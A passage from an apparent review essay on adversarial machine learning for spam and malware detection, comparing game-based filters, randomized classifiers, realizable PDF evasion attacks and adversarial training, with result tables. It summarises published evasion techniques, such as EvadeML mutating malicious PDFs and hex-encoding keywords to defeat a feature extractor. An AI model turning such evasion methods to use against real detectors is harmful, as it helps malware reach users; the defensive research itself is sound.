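They then used the sampled version, with half of the originals, against a spammer who could add two words, on three email collections:

| Collection | Filter | Correct | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | Risk analysis | 90.4% | 3.7% | 18.7% |
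| Spambase | Naive Bayes | 72.4% | 6.6% | 60.1% |
| Enron-Spam | Risk analysis | 82.4% | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| Enron-Spam | Naive Bayes | 53.4% | 28.3% | 100% |
| Ling-Spam | Risk analysis | 95.8% | 3.9% | 5.7% |
| Ling-Spam | Naive Bayes | 80.0% | 4.0% | 100% |

The improvement over naive Bayes is large in all three, but a mail provider could not use a filter that blocks 13 per cent of legitimate mail. As in the other tests, the attacks came from a simulated spammer of the kind the filter was designed to handle.

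Naveiro and colleagues conclude that the time savings let them solve large problems and use the method in operational settings, but their experiments don't show this. Li and Vorobeychik had already used far more features in 2014, and the spammer in the model of Brückner and colleagues typically added many more than two words. If the spammer may add up to 20 words, a message containing 25 of the listed words could have come from about 33.5 million originals. The limit of one or two words is a perturbation budget, so the designer again relies on a fixed limit that he has to guess, this time to keep the calculation short.

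### Larger models

The 2019 method needs a classifier that estimates how often each kind of message occurs in each class, as naive Bayes does. Most neural networks estimate only the class, and Naveiro and colleagues left them for later work. In 2021, Gallego Alcalá worked on the problem of scale by combining adversarial risk analysis with faster methods of approximate Bayesian inference. His tests include images of handwritten digits, altered by standard attack algorithms that make small changes chosen to mislead the classifier. For such attacks, the designer is mostly uncertain about the size of the change and the algorithm that makes it, and less about what success is worth to the attacker.

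*How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, by Ding, Jin and colleagues, also deals with deep neural networks, but "Bayesian" here describes the adversary, who picks his change by a statistical method instead of always choosing the most damaging one. This is a different problem from a designer's uncertainty about what the attacker wants.

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) returned to the Bayesian game and let the designer use any rule that sorts items into two classes. It showed that he need only search threshold rules with a small number of parameters. That number does not grow with the number of possible items, which removes much of the computational difficulty for this class of games. The paper illustrated the result with simulated games, including one about credit card fraud based on distributions from a real data set.

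Their result also helps a designer who doesn't want to settle on one classifier in advance. He can adjust the parameters after each item and, over time, do almost as well as the best fixed choice. But he needs to learn soon after each decision whether it was right, and a card company often learns of a fraud only when the customer reads the statement.

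## Why were the models linear, and was solving the game too expensive?

The Bayesian filter of Naveiro and colleagues needed a lot of computation for every email. The earlier games kept the calculation manageable mainly by using linear classifiers, such as naive Bayes, which add up a fixed weight for each feature.

### What a linear score makes easier

Deleting the word "free" lowers a linear filter's score by the same amount whatever else the message contains. The attacker can therefore list each possible change with its cost and the amount it lowers the score. If he may delete 25 words from a message of 100, he deletes the 25 with the highest weights. If the effect of each deletion depended on the others, he might have to compare about 2.4 × 10²³ sets of 25 words.

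Researchers who test filters can use the same shortcut. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked several linear filters with the most damaging change of a given size d. If the features of a malicious item x can take any value, that change is

x′ = x − d · w/|w|,

where w is the list of weights. The attacker moves the item straight towards the innocent side of the boundary, and nobody has to search for the best attack.

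The problem is harder when changes are all-or-nothing and have different costs. Suppose a message scores 5.5 above the threshold. One change lowers the score by 5 and costs 4, and another lowers it by 6 and costs 5. The first lowers the score more per unit of cost, but it leaves the message blocked, and adding the second brings the total cost to 9. The second alone is enough and costs 5. This is the knapsack problem again. No known method solves it quickly in every case, but good approximate methods exist.

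If features vary continuously and the cost is a squared distance, the attacker's problem is usually convex. Roughly, his total cost forms a bowl with one lowest point, which an algorithm can find by moving downhill. The designer's problem is usually convex too when the messages are fixed. This holds for both players because the score multiplies weights by feature values, so it is linear in either one when the other is fixed. An algorithm can then adjust both players' actions together until neither wants to change. With a curved boundary, the attacker's cost can have several low points. Rota Bulò and colleagues point out that for many kernels, a game in which the attacker alters his messages directly might have no equilibrium.

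### The unrestricted game

In the 2004 game, the designer can in principle choose any rule that sorts messages into two classes. With n yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ possible messages and 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible rules. Dalvi and colleagues noted that, for games that aren't zero-sum, the best known algorithms for finding a Nash equilibrium can take time exponential in the number of actions. The search can therefore take time triply exponential in the number of features. Three features give 8 messages and 256 rules, and an algorithm whose running time doubled with each added rule could need about 10⁷⁷ steps.

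They also considered correlated equilibrium, a looser solution in which a shared signal can coordinate the players. It is much faster to compute than a Nash equilibrium for the same number of actions, but the number of actions is still doubly exponential in the number of features. When each change either costs one unit or is impossible, they could find a Nash equilibrium in a time that grows moderately with the number of possible messages, but that number doubles with every new word, and the players would have to know the probability of each message.

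These estimates are for the worst case, in which the designer searches every possible rule. A designer who has already chosen a linear filter doesn't need to search them all, so the estimates are little help in judging how much computation was needed for the games that researchers actually solved.

### One move each

Dalvi and colleagues avoided searching for an equilibrium by letting each player move only once. They then had to calculate only the spammer's lowest-cost disguise and the filter's reply.

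For the disguise, they rounded all changes in score to whole numbers of small steps and used dynamic programming, a method that solves small versions of a problem and stores the answers for use in larger ones. Let F(i, s) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by s steps when the spammer may change only the first i features. Then

F(i, s) = the minimum, over all options for feature i, of [cost of the option + F(i − 1, s − steps gained)].

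One option is to leave the feature unchanged, which has zero cost and zero gain. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of steps multiplied by the total number of values that the features can take. For a message 5.5 above the threshold, with steps of 0.01 and 1,000 words that can each be present or absent, the computation takes at most about 1.1 million operations. Trying every combination of words would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Smaller steps give a more exact answer but need more computation.

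Two pruning rules save more time. The first rules out messages that the attacker cannot profitably disguise. In the three-word example, where delivery is worth 20 added words, the program can skip any message that scores more than 20 above the threshold. When several new values for a feature cost the same, the second rule keeps only the one that lowers the score most.

The filter has to work out which spam messages the spammer would have disguised as the message it received. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if a message is the best disguise for some original, it is also the best disguise for any version partway between the two. The filter can therefore undo each possible change on its own and test whether the spammer would have disguised the result as the received message. If a change fails this test, the filter can ignore every combination that includes it. Even so, a message with 20 suspicious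 words could have come from more than a million originals. Counting only the 20 that are one change away gives a lower limit on the probability that the message is disguised spam. In their experiments, this lower limit alone worked well.

When the spammer added words at a fixed price or swapped synonyms, both players' calculations took less than 5 milliseconds per email on average. When the price depended on word length, the spammer's calculation took about 500 milliseconds, and longest for the highest-scoring messages, but the filter's still took less than 5. At 5 milliseconds per email, one computer could filter about 17 million emails a day. A provider's mail would contain more varied words than the two small test collections, but computing time is still a weak objection to this filter.

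The calculation relies on the score being a sum of separate contributions from each feature. Dalvi and colleagues left decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and support vector machines for future work.

### Conditions for a single equilibrium

The Nash filters of 2012 do solve for an equilibrium, and Brückner and colleagues wanted a game with exactly one. When all messages count equally, the players minimise these costs:

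- Designer: average loss on the altered messages + (p/2) · |w|²
- Sender: average loss from high scores + (q/2) · average of |x′ − x|²

The term with p is regularization, a penalty on large weights that keeps a filter from fitting its training examples too closely. The term with q is the manipulation cost, whose weight, q, Brückner and colleagues had found hard to estimate from old mail.

Brückner and colleagues' proof requires the losses to be smooth and convex, which rules out counting mistakes, because a count jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. They used the logistic loss for one filter and, for the other, two straight lines joined by a piece of a cosine curve. The proof also requires each player's set of actions to be convex, so the sender in the model can add 0.3 of a word. They expected these fractional changes to make the filter more defensive than it should be, but less defensive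 than a worst-case filter.

They also require the two players' losses to have the same curvature at every score, which they call a "crucial restriction". If the designer picks the logistic loss, for example, the sender's loss has to be its mirror image. The players can still weight individual messages differently, but the designer's choice determines how the sender's loss rises with the score. A real spammer mostly cares whether the message arrives. The restriction is therefore another assumption about the attacker's payoffs, this one made so that the proof works.

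The last important condition links the two penalties. In the unweighted case, one equilibrium is guaranteed for the logistic filter if

p · q ≥ 1,

and for the support vector machine if the product is strictly greater than 1. If manipulation is expensive, with q at 8, the designer needs a p of at least 0.125. If it is cheap, with q at 0.1, he needs a p of at least 10. Cheap manipulation therefore forces him to use a heavily regularized classifier, whose small weights make less use of the differences between spam and legitimate mail in the training examples.

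The sender's best response shows why large weights and cheap manipulation are a difficult combination. With the logistic loss, it is

x′ = x − (s/q) · w,

where s lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for messages that still score high. He can therefore lower a message's score by at most |w|²/q. If |w|² is 4, this is at most 0.5 when q is 8, but up to 40 when q is 0.1. When each player reacts strongly to the other, there may be more than one pair of actions that neither wants to leave. Strong penalties hold the weights near zero and the messages near their original form, and this makes the reactions weaker.

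Unequal weights can make the condition much stricter. If each player puts half of its total weight on the same four messages in a sample of 400 emails, the product p · q has to be at least about 25. This could matter to a mail provider that cares most about a few business-critical messages if their senders care about them just as much.

Brückner and colleagues considered the link between the penalties sensible because, if spammers can easily change their messages, old mail predicts new mail poorly and a filter should not fit the old mail closely. Rota Bulò and colleagues objected that enforcing the condition "might be counterproductive". A designer can satisfy it by raising p, which limits the filter, or by raising q, which overstates the attacker's penalty for manipulating messages. They argued that either choice may leave the filter with a boundary around legitimate mail that is loose enough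 to admit disguised spam.

Both arguments are reasonable, but the value of 1 comes from a proof about uniqueness, not from measurements of a filter's error rate. A designer who doubts that spammers play equilibria has little reason to give up accuracy to make the equilibrium unique.

### Convergence and running time

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Brückner and colleagues tested what happens when it is violated. They repeatedly drew 400 emails from the mail provider's collection and ran two algorithms from random starting points. The algorithms always found the same equilibrium when the condition held, and they still did when the product of the regularization penalties was only a quarter of the value the theorem requires. At an eighth and a sixteenth, some runs didn't converge or headed toward different equilibria. (These are the values in the text, but the graph's legend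 gives a sixteenth and a sixty-fourth.)

The samples were small compared with the collections they came from, which held between about 75,000 and 170,000 emails and between about 215,000 and 582,000 different words. In the game, the sender chooses a new version of every training email, so the number of unknowns grows quickly as emails are added. With one unknown per email for each different word in the collection, 400 emails from the provider's collection would have given about 217 million unknowns. Brückner and colleagues reduced this by describing each email with 400 numbers that relate it to the 400 training emails. The unknowns are then 400 weights and 160,000 numbers for the altered emails. The total is about 10 million for 3,200 emails and would be about 10 billion for 100,000.

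Brückner and colleagues measured running times on samples of 50 to 3,200 emails. One of the two algorithms needed only a few rounds but had to solve several optimization problems in each, and it took up to 150 times as long as training the corresponding ordinary filter. The other had much simpler rounds but often needed several thousand of them. They could not say which was faster overall.

If training took 150 times as long, a filter that normally trains in one minute would need two and a half hours. That would be acceptable for a provider that retrained overnight, but not for Facebook, which updated its filter almost continuously. Only training would be slower. Once trained, the linear Nash filter is a list of weights and can sort mail as fast as any other linear filter, whereas the Bayesian filter has to simulate the attacker again for each message.

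Tuning adds to the training time because the designer has to solve a new game for every combination of penalties he tries. For their own filter, Rota Bulò and colleagues tried five values for each player's penalty and four limits on the size of the weights, so they had 100 games to solve for each training set.

The Nash filters' advantage over ordinary filters also shrank as the samples grew, and Brückner and colleagues concluded that the Nash filters were most useful for small to medium samples. A large provider with plenty of labelled mail would therefore spend the most training time for the smallest improvement. It could save time by training on a sample, but it would lose whatever the filter could have learned from the rest of its mail. This is a stronger objection than running time alone, though the evidence comes from a single collection of emails.

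### Beyond linear filters

Many spam filters of the time were already linear. Dalvi and colleagues called naive Bayes the "de facto standard" for spam filtering, and twelve years later Rota Bulò and colleagues still described linear classifiers as a typical choice, especially for spam. A provider that already used a linear filter had no reason to reject a game for its linear classifier. The restriction mattered more for operators who used other methods, such as Facebook with its random forests. Linear filters also make the attacker's work easier, because Lowd and Meek's query method relies on their fixed weights.

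Brückner and colleagues developed a kernel version of the Nash filters that can draw a curved boundary. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assumed that every altered message is a weighted combination of the training emails in the kernel's feature space, and they measured the manipulation cost as a distance in that space. That distance may not reflect a spammer's cost of changing words well. A point in the space also may not correspond to any real email, and finding a message close to it is a difficult problem in itself. The filter's designer can skip this step because he needs only the boundary. Their spam experiments used a linear kernel, so they don't show how well a curved filter would have worked.

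Rota Bulò and colleagues let both players randomise. The designer chooses a mean and a spread for each weight of a support vector machine, and the attacker does the same for each feature of each item. Each player chooses these values to minimise its average cost. The exact averages have no simple formula, so the method treats each item's score as normally distributed, a reasonable approximation when there are many features.

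Rota Bulò and colleagues gave up the guarantee of a single equilibrium so that they could keep the standard form of the support vector machine. In their tests on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files, their randomized filter was at least about as robust as the Nash support vector machine. This doesn't show that dropping the guarantee helped, because the two methods also differ in other ways and both were tuned for robustness without requiring a unique equilibrium. They showed a curved boundary only on a two-dimensional example, where it enclosed the legitimate items more tightly but caused more false alarms. The larger tests used linear filters, training sets of 1,000 items and at most 1,000 features.

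Li and Vorobeychik dealt with a different restriction. The Nash and Stackelberg filters of Brückner and his co-authors treat features as continuous, but a spam filter often records only whether a word is present. In their 2018 paper, Li and Vorobeychik wrote the Stackelberg game for such features as an integer program, an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. They called the basic version "quite intractable" and made it manageable in two ways. They grouped similar attackers together, and they used constraint generation, which works roughly as follows:

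1. Find the best filter against a short list of attacks.
2. Work out the attackers' best responses to that filter.
3. Add any new attacks to the list and repeat until there are none.

The program can find the optimal filter this way without listing every possible attack in advance. It handles a wider range of manipulation costs than the earlier games, including free swaps between synonyms, but the classifier still has to be linear and use regularization that sets many weights to exactly zero. The program therefore chooses the features and accounts for the attacker at the same time.

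Li and Vorobeychik's retraining method works with any learning algorithm, so it is not restricted to linear classifiers. It resembles adversarial training, which itself requires extra computation. They found that it performed nearly as well as the integer program and scaled much better, but it does not give the exact solution. If it converges, it minimises an upper bound on the loss that the attacker can cause, and another filter may have a lower true loss.

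## Did tests against simulated attackers show that the classifiers worked?

The game-based filters mostly did well in their designers' experiments, but in many of those experiments the spammer was a program that behaved exactly as the filter assumed. The designer specified the attacker's goals and the cost of each change to a message, computed the best filter against that attacker, then had the same attacker alter the test mail and counted the filter's mistakes. A good result shows that the calculation works, that its approximations do little harm, and that the filter works on messages it wasn't trained on. It doesn't show that real spammers have those goals and costs, because the filter and the test both assume them.

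### The results of 2004

Dalvi and colleagues ran their most detailed test on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the same list. They divided it into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, training on the other nine. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the two filters missed these numbers of spam messages:

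| What the spammer does | Plain naive Bayes | Revised filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Adds words at a fixed price | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Swaps synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The plain filter blocked two legitimate messages in every case. The revised filter blocked one when the spammer swapped synonyms and otherwise none.

The first column shows that every spam message got past naive Bayes when the attacker knew all its weights and could add 20 words. That finding holds whatever one thinks of the revised filter, but it assumes that the attacker would be willing to add 20 words to get a message delivered.

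The revised filter missed 93 spam messages, almost the same as the 94 that naive Bayes missed before any attack. Those 94 needed no disguise, so the spammer disguised only the other 387, and the revised filter caught 388 messages in all. At the higher penalties, naive Bayes missed 124 and 165 messages before the attack, and the revised filter missed 123 and 164 after it. The revised filter had apparently undone nearly all the disguises. It could do this because it was given the spammer's method of making them, and the experiment did not test a spammer who added one word more than necessary.

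With synonyms, the revised filter missed 70 more messages than naive Bayes had missed before the attack, even though the designer had modeled the spammer correctly. This is still far better than 408, but about a third of the spam got through.

The spammer planned all these disguises against plain naive Bayes, so the figure of 93 describes the revised filter before any spammer has reacted to it. The choice of mail probably also helped. The strongest signs of legitimate mail in Ling-Spam were presumably linguistics terms, and few of its legitimate messages would have mixed them with advertising language. A commercial provider's customers receive newsletters and special offers they asked for, so disguised spam would be harder to tell from their legitimate mail.

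Dalvi and colleagues also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on their second collection, whose legitimate messages were about conferences and jobs. The filters performed only slightly worse than filters trained on that collection. The researchers meant this to test ordinary drift. The results suggest that the filters tolerate a change of topic, but do not show whether spammers behave as the model assumes.

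### What the defence costs when nobody attacks

Brückner and colleagues wrote that they could not be certain that real spammers play an equilibrium, so they began with a "semi-artificial" test. The designer computed a filter from 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails. A simulated sender drew a separate sample of the same size and altered it according to the equilibrium strategy. They also ran the test with a sender who changed nothing, which shows what the designer loses by preparing for an attack that doesn't happen.

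The table gives F-measures, averaged over 100 repetitions, for ordinary logistic regression and its Nash version. The F-measure combines the share of spam that a filter catches with the share of blocked messages that are spam, and a perfect filter scores 1.

| Collection | Ordinary, mail unaltered | Nash, mail unaltered | Ordinary, mail altered | Nash, mail altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
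| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the Nash filter gained 0.013 when the sender attacked and lost 0.033 when he didn't. With simple averaging of the scores, the sender would have to attack about 72 per cent of the time for the Nash filter to score higher overall. On the mailing lists, 14 per cent would be enough. The Nash support vector machine lost less on the provider's unaltered mail (0.016) but also gained slightly less on the altered mail.

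The attack was mild, lowering the ordinary filter's score on the provider's mail from 0.957 to 0.912, whereas the simulated spammer in the 2004 test made naive Bayes miss all the spam. Most of that difference probably comes from the actions each team allowed its attacker and the costs it assigned to them. Neither result measures how much damage a real spammer could do.

The F-measure also doesn't show how many legitimate messages a filter blocks, which matters to a mail provider. A filter that catches 90 per cent of spam and is right about 98 per cent of the messages it blocks scores 0.938. A filter that catches 98 per cent of spam and is right about 90 per cent of the messages it blocks gets the same score, but it blocks about 109 legitimate messages for every 1,000 spam messages received, compared with about 18 for the first filter.

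### Mail that real senders wrote later

Brückner and colleagues' main test used real email rather than a simulated spammer. They trained the filters on samples of the oldest mail in each of the four collections and tested them on mail sent later. The provider's collection ran from June 2007 to April 2010, the mailing lists from April 1999 to May 2006, and the private mail from August 2005 to March 2010. TREC 2007, a public benchmark, covered only April to July 2007.

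They split the later mail in each collection into 20 consecutive batches. They trained 20 versions of each filter on different samples, compared the filters' average F-measures on each batch, and counted a win when the difference was statistically significant. The four collections gave 80 comparisons for each pair of filters.

Brückner and Scheffer had run almost the same test on their Stackelberg filters in 2011, using the same four collections. The table shows wins and losses from both papers, and the remaining comparisons found no significant difference. The worst-case filters in the last column assume an attacker who removes words or, in the 2011 paper, scales features down.

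| Game-based filter | Against ordinary support vector machine | Against ordinary logistic regression | Against worst-case filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression, 2012 | 57 to 8 | 59 to 5 | 57 to 5 |
| Nash support vector machine, 2012 | 65 to 2 | 71 to 2 | 57 to 3 |
| Nash logistic regression, 2011 | 72 to 0 | 72 to 0 | 40 to 6 |
| Stackelberg, logistic loss, 2011 | 69 to 6 | 57 to 5 | 30 to 18 |
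| Stackelberg, linear loss, 2011 | 54 to 6 | 48 to 6 | 23 to 20 |

This is much better evidence than a test against the designer's own attacker, because nobody wrote the mail to suit the model. The game-based filters clearly beat the ordinary ones in both papers. The 2012 paper also included a control, a support vector machine trained with the same loss function as the Nash version but without an attacker. The Nash version beat it 74 to 2, so the loss function alone can't explain the advantage.

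The size of the advantage varied between collections, which a count of wins doesn't show. Brückner and colleagues found the largest advantage on the provider's mail, where the graph of their results covers F-measures from 0.76 to 0.94. On TREC 2007, the filters performed similarly, and the graph covers only 0.93 to 0.99. The researchers attributed this to the short period the collection covers, in which the mail hardly had time to change.

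That explanation also suggests that an operator who retrains often would gain less. All the filters learned from mail at the start of the period and then stayed the same, for nearly three years on the provider's mail and about seven on the mailing lists. A provider that retrains every night always trains on recent mail, which is closer to the situation in TREC 2007, where the game-based filters had little advantage. Their advantage also shrank as the number of training emails grew.

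The ordinary filters ranked differently in the two papers. In 2011 logistic regression beat the support vector machine 44 to 6, while in 2012 the support vector machine won 40 to 2. This is probably because the tuning changed. In 2011 Brückner and Scheffer tuned each filter on its own sample of old mail, and in 2012 the three authors tuned on slightly newer mail. If so, tuning may also explain some of the difference between game-based and ordinary filters, although the game-based filters won under both procedures.

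A filter can also work well on later mail even if its model of the spammer is wrong. Brückner and Scheffer showed that their Stackelberg filter with linear loss, which keeps a wider margin for spam, is the same as an older method, the support vector machine with uneven margins. A designer with no theory of how spammers respond could choose that filter because spam varies more than legitimate mail. The filter's better results therefore support using a wider margin, but they are only indirect evidence for the game model.

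The significance tests compare versions of a filter trained on different samples of the same old mail, so they show only that a filter's better result didn't depend on which of those emails it was trained on. The result might not hold for another provider's mail. Consecutive batches from one collection are also far from independent, since the same spam campaign can run through several of them.

The largest gap is that none of these senders had faced a Nash or Stackelberg filter, so their mail can't show what would happen once a provider installed one and spammers began writing mail to get past it. For the same reason, the mail was poorly suited to deciding whether the attacker moves after the designer, as in the Stackelberg game, or at the same time. The best Stackelberg filter beat the Nash filter only narrowly, 16 to 14.

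Testing how spammers react to a filter would require running it live on enough mailboxes for them to care about it. Even then, it would be difficult to tell which of their changes were responses to the filter.

### An attacker the filter was not built for

A designer without a live mail system can at least test his filter against a different simulated attacker. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) give a general method for such tests in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, which first appeared in 2014. The tester describes the attacker's goal, her knowledge of the system and her capability, meaning what she can change. They apply the method to spam filtering, network intrusion detection and biometric authentication, where an attacker might present a fake trait.

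Rota Bulò and colleagues used this method to test game-based filters against an attacker who doesn't play the equilibrium. They assumed she knew the filter perfectly and measured how quickly detection fell as she was allowed more changes, so each filter faced an attack computed from its own weights, unlike the revised filter of 2004. They also fixed the false-alarm rate at 1 per cent and reported the share of attacks caught, which matters more to a mail provider than the F-measure.

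In the spam test, on mail from TREC 2007, the attacker could add or remove the words with the largest weights. With no attack, all the filters did about equally well. Under stronger attacks, the Nash support vector machine was no more secure than the ordinary one. Only the worst-case filter and the randomized filter that Rota Bulò and colleagues had proposed were more secure. The results on malicious PDF files were similar, except that these two filters caught slightly less malware when there was no attack. The Nash support vector machine did beat the ordinary one at telling handwritten digits apart.

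Rota Bulò and colleagues explain the spam result by how the filters spread their weights. Suppose a message scores 4.5 points above the threshold. The spammer can get it through by removing one word worth 5 points, but has to remove five words if each is worth 1 point. The worst-case and randomized filters had more even weights, which would slow down almost any attacker.

The ranking of the filters thus depends on the test. The Nash support vector machine had beaten a worst-case filter 57 to 3 on later mail, but a filter of the same worst-case type held up better against a strong, informed attacker. A provider would have to decide which test is closer to its own situation. The second test isn't fully independent of the designer either, because Rota Bulò and colleagues chose each filter's settings by how well the filter resisted the same kind of attack on a separate set of items. They changed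 the attacker's strategy, but the designer still knew what sort of attack to expect.

### Attacks that produce working malware

The attackers in all these simulations alter a list of features. Nobody checks whether a real message or file could have those features and still serve the attacker's purpose. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, measured how much skipping this check matters for detectors of malicious PDF files.

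They point out that the usual model allows impossible changes and measures possible ones badly. Adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, but the model lets an attacker add the object and shrink the file at the same time. An attacker can pad a program with instructions that do nothing, but the model counts this as a large and costly change. Deleting a single JavaScript tag counts as a small change, though it may stop the malware from working.

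The attacks on real files used EvadeML, a program by Xu and colleagues that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It produces 48 variants at a time and opens each in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running dangerous files, to see whether it still behaves maliciously. It also gets the detector's score for each variant, then alters the most promising ones further, for up to 20 generations.

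Tong and colleagues hardened four detectors with Li and Vorobeychik's retraining method, once using a simplified attack on the feature list and once using EvadeML. They then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files kept out of training. The table shows how many of the 100 failed to evade each detector. The last column is for a simplified attack that cannot change certain features.

| Detector | No retraining | Simplified attack | EvadeML | Simplified attack, some features fixed |
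|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure, 6,087 features) | 16 | 62 | 96 | 87 |
| Hidost (structure, 961 features) | 2 | 70 | 98 | 100 |
| PDFRate (content, 135 numerical features) | 2 | 100 | 96 | not applicable |
| PDFRate (content, 135 yes-or-no features) | 100 | 100 | not needed | 100 |

SL2013 and Hidost examine how the objects in a file are linked together. Retraining them on the simplified attack stopped many attacks, but about a third of the files still got past, so the simplified attack was a useful but inadequate stand-in. With 100 files, chance could move a figure such as 62 by about ten either way, much less than the gap between 62 and 96.

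PDFRate uses a file's content and details such as its size and how often certain keywords occur. Here the simplified model was fully adequate, and the numerical version did at least as well when retrained on it as when retrained on EvadeML. The yes-or-no version resisted EvadeML without any retraining, which surprised Tong and colleagues. But when they set the detectors to raise very few false alarms, the ones retrained on the simplified attack caught less of the unaltered malware.

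Tong and colleagues improved the simplified model by identifying "conserved" features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware. An example is the path in a PDF that makes it run a script on opening. Only eight of SL2013's 6,087 features were conserved, and Hidost had seven. Forbidding the simulated attacker to change them raised the number of failed attacks from 62 to 87 for SL2013 and from 70 to 100 for Hidost. Knowing a little about the attacker's real constraints thus made up most of the difference. Choosing the features by common sense was less reliable. When they fixed only the features related to JavaScript, SL2013 stopped all 100 files but Hidost stopped only 53.

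The detectors retrained on EvadeML did well partly because EvadeML was also the test, so these results are circular too, even though the attack used real files. Tong and colleagues therefore tried other attacks. One was MalGAN, in which a neural network learns which features to add to a malicious file. In most cases the detectors retrained on EvadeML stopped none of its attempts, while those retrained on the simplified attack with conserved features stopped all of them. (MalGAN's output was a list of features, but Tong and colleagues argued that an attacker could easily add the matching objects to a file.)

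Another attack exploited a flaw in PDFRate's feature extractor by writing names such as "JavaScript" in hexadecimal code, so that the extractor no longer recognised them. The numerical PDFRate stopped only about 30 per cent of these files after retraining on EvadeML, but all of them after retraining on the simplified attack. Training against one realistic attack had probably fitted the detectors too closely to that attack. The simplified attacker could change nearly anything in exchange for a penalty, so training against it covered a wider range of changes.

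The study covers one kind of file and one way of hardening a detector, and it did not test the Nash or Stackelberg filters. The simplified model may be closer to reality for additions to email, since a spammer can add almost any word. Its treatment of deletions is more doubtful. Tong and colleagues suggest that a link or an attachment could be spam's equivalent of a conserved feature, because the message often needs it to work. The sender in Brückner and colleagues' model faced no such restriction and deleted about 31 words from an average spam message in the provider's collection. A sandbox can show whether an altered PDF still runs its malicious code, but it is much harder to check automatically whether an advertisement with 31 words missing would still produce sales.

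## Does adversarial training still assume the attacker's goals, limits and knowledge?

Tong and colleagues hardened their malware detectors by attacking them and retraining them on the results. Adversarial training does this while a neural network is still learning, generating new attacks at every training step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the method its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their attacker could change every pixel of an image by a small amount.

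### The objective and the training loop

Let θ stand for the network's weights, x for an image and y for its correct class. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that rises as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss. Mądry and colleagues first let an attacker add to each image a change δ from a set S of allowed changes:

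min over θ of the average, over all (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the designer solves the outer minimization. In the experiments, S contains every change that moves no pixel by more than ε. For MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, ε is 0.3. For CIFAR10, a public collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with pixel values from 0 to 255, ε is 8.

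Finding the exact worst change is too slow for networks of a useful size, so the training loop approximates it:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random allowed change to each.
2. Use the gradient to find out, for every pixel, whether a higher or a lower value would increase the loss.
3. Move each pixel a small fixed step in that direction. If this takes a pixel more than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit.
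4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Mądry and colleagues did this 40 times for the digits and 7 times for the photographs.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and go on to the next batch.

Each adjustment changes the network, so the next attack has to search for weaknesses again. After this training, the digit network classified 98.8 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 89.3 per cent under the strongest attack in the paper. An ordinary network fell from 99.2 to 6.4 per cent under a much simpler, one-step attack. On the photographs, the trained network's accuracy was 87.3 per cent without an attack and 45.8 per cent under the strongest one, which Mądry and colleagues called "still far from satisfactory".

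### Where the early assumptions went

Every assumption of the 2004 spam game has a counterpart in adversarial training. It is a zero-sum game like the one Globerson and Roweis built in 2006, but with a limit on pixel changes instead of a limit of K feature deletions, and a neural network instead of a linear classifier.

| Assumption | Spam game of 2004 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | 20 units for each delivered message | The highest possible loss for the model |
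| What a change costs | For example, 1 unit per added word | Nothing within the budget; larger changes are impossible |
| What he knows | The plain filter in full, but not the revised one | All the weights of the current model |
| How well he chooses | Always the lowest-cost disguise | The worst change that a short search can find |
| Which items he alters | Malicious ones only | Every training item |

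Rios Insua and colleagues write that attackers almost never have full knowledge of the model, except perhaps insiders, though they accept the assumption as useful where the attacker has time to study a finished system. Assuming full knowledge errs on the safe side for a defender, because an attacker who knows less still has to choose from the same set S. On the photographs, a seven-step attack left 50.0 per cent of images correctly classified when the attacker had the network's own weights, and 64.2 per cent when it had only those of a separately trained copy.

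However, a designer can't count on attackers being much weaker when they can't see the model. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, found that these attackers can do almost as well as those who can see it, if they know enough about its training data or training process. The survey also criticizes researchers for being vague about what their attackers know, which makes published attacks hard to compare.

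Adversarial training replaces the assumption that the attacker chooses well with the assumption that the designer's own search finds attacks close to the strongest possible. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and got very similar losses every time. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but granted that isolated, more damaging changes might exist. The search can't be too crude, because when large changes to the image were allowed, networks trained on one-step attacks learned to resist those attacks but had no resistance to attacks with more steps.

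The last row of the table matters for spam and malware. Vorobeychik notes that in detection problems only the senders of malicious items want to evade the classifier. A designer who alters every training item also prepares for innocent senders who disguise their mail as spam, and probably loses some accuracy as a result. Altering only the malicious items during training avoids this.

### What the designer no longer has to estimate

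Adversarial training does not require knowing the attacker's costs, which Brückner and colleagues could not reliably estimate from old mail, or how much he values a delivered message. A model that withstands every change in S does so whatever the attacker earns. By the minimax argument, an attacker who chooses badly within S also does no more harm than the worst change in S. The spammer who got past the revised filter of 2004 by carelessly adding a fourth word would gain nothing by it against an adversarially trained model, as long as S includes four added words and the search has found the worst case.

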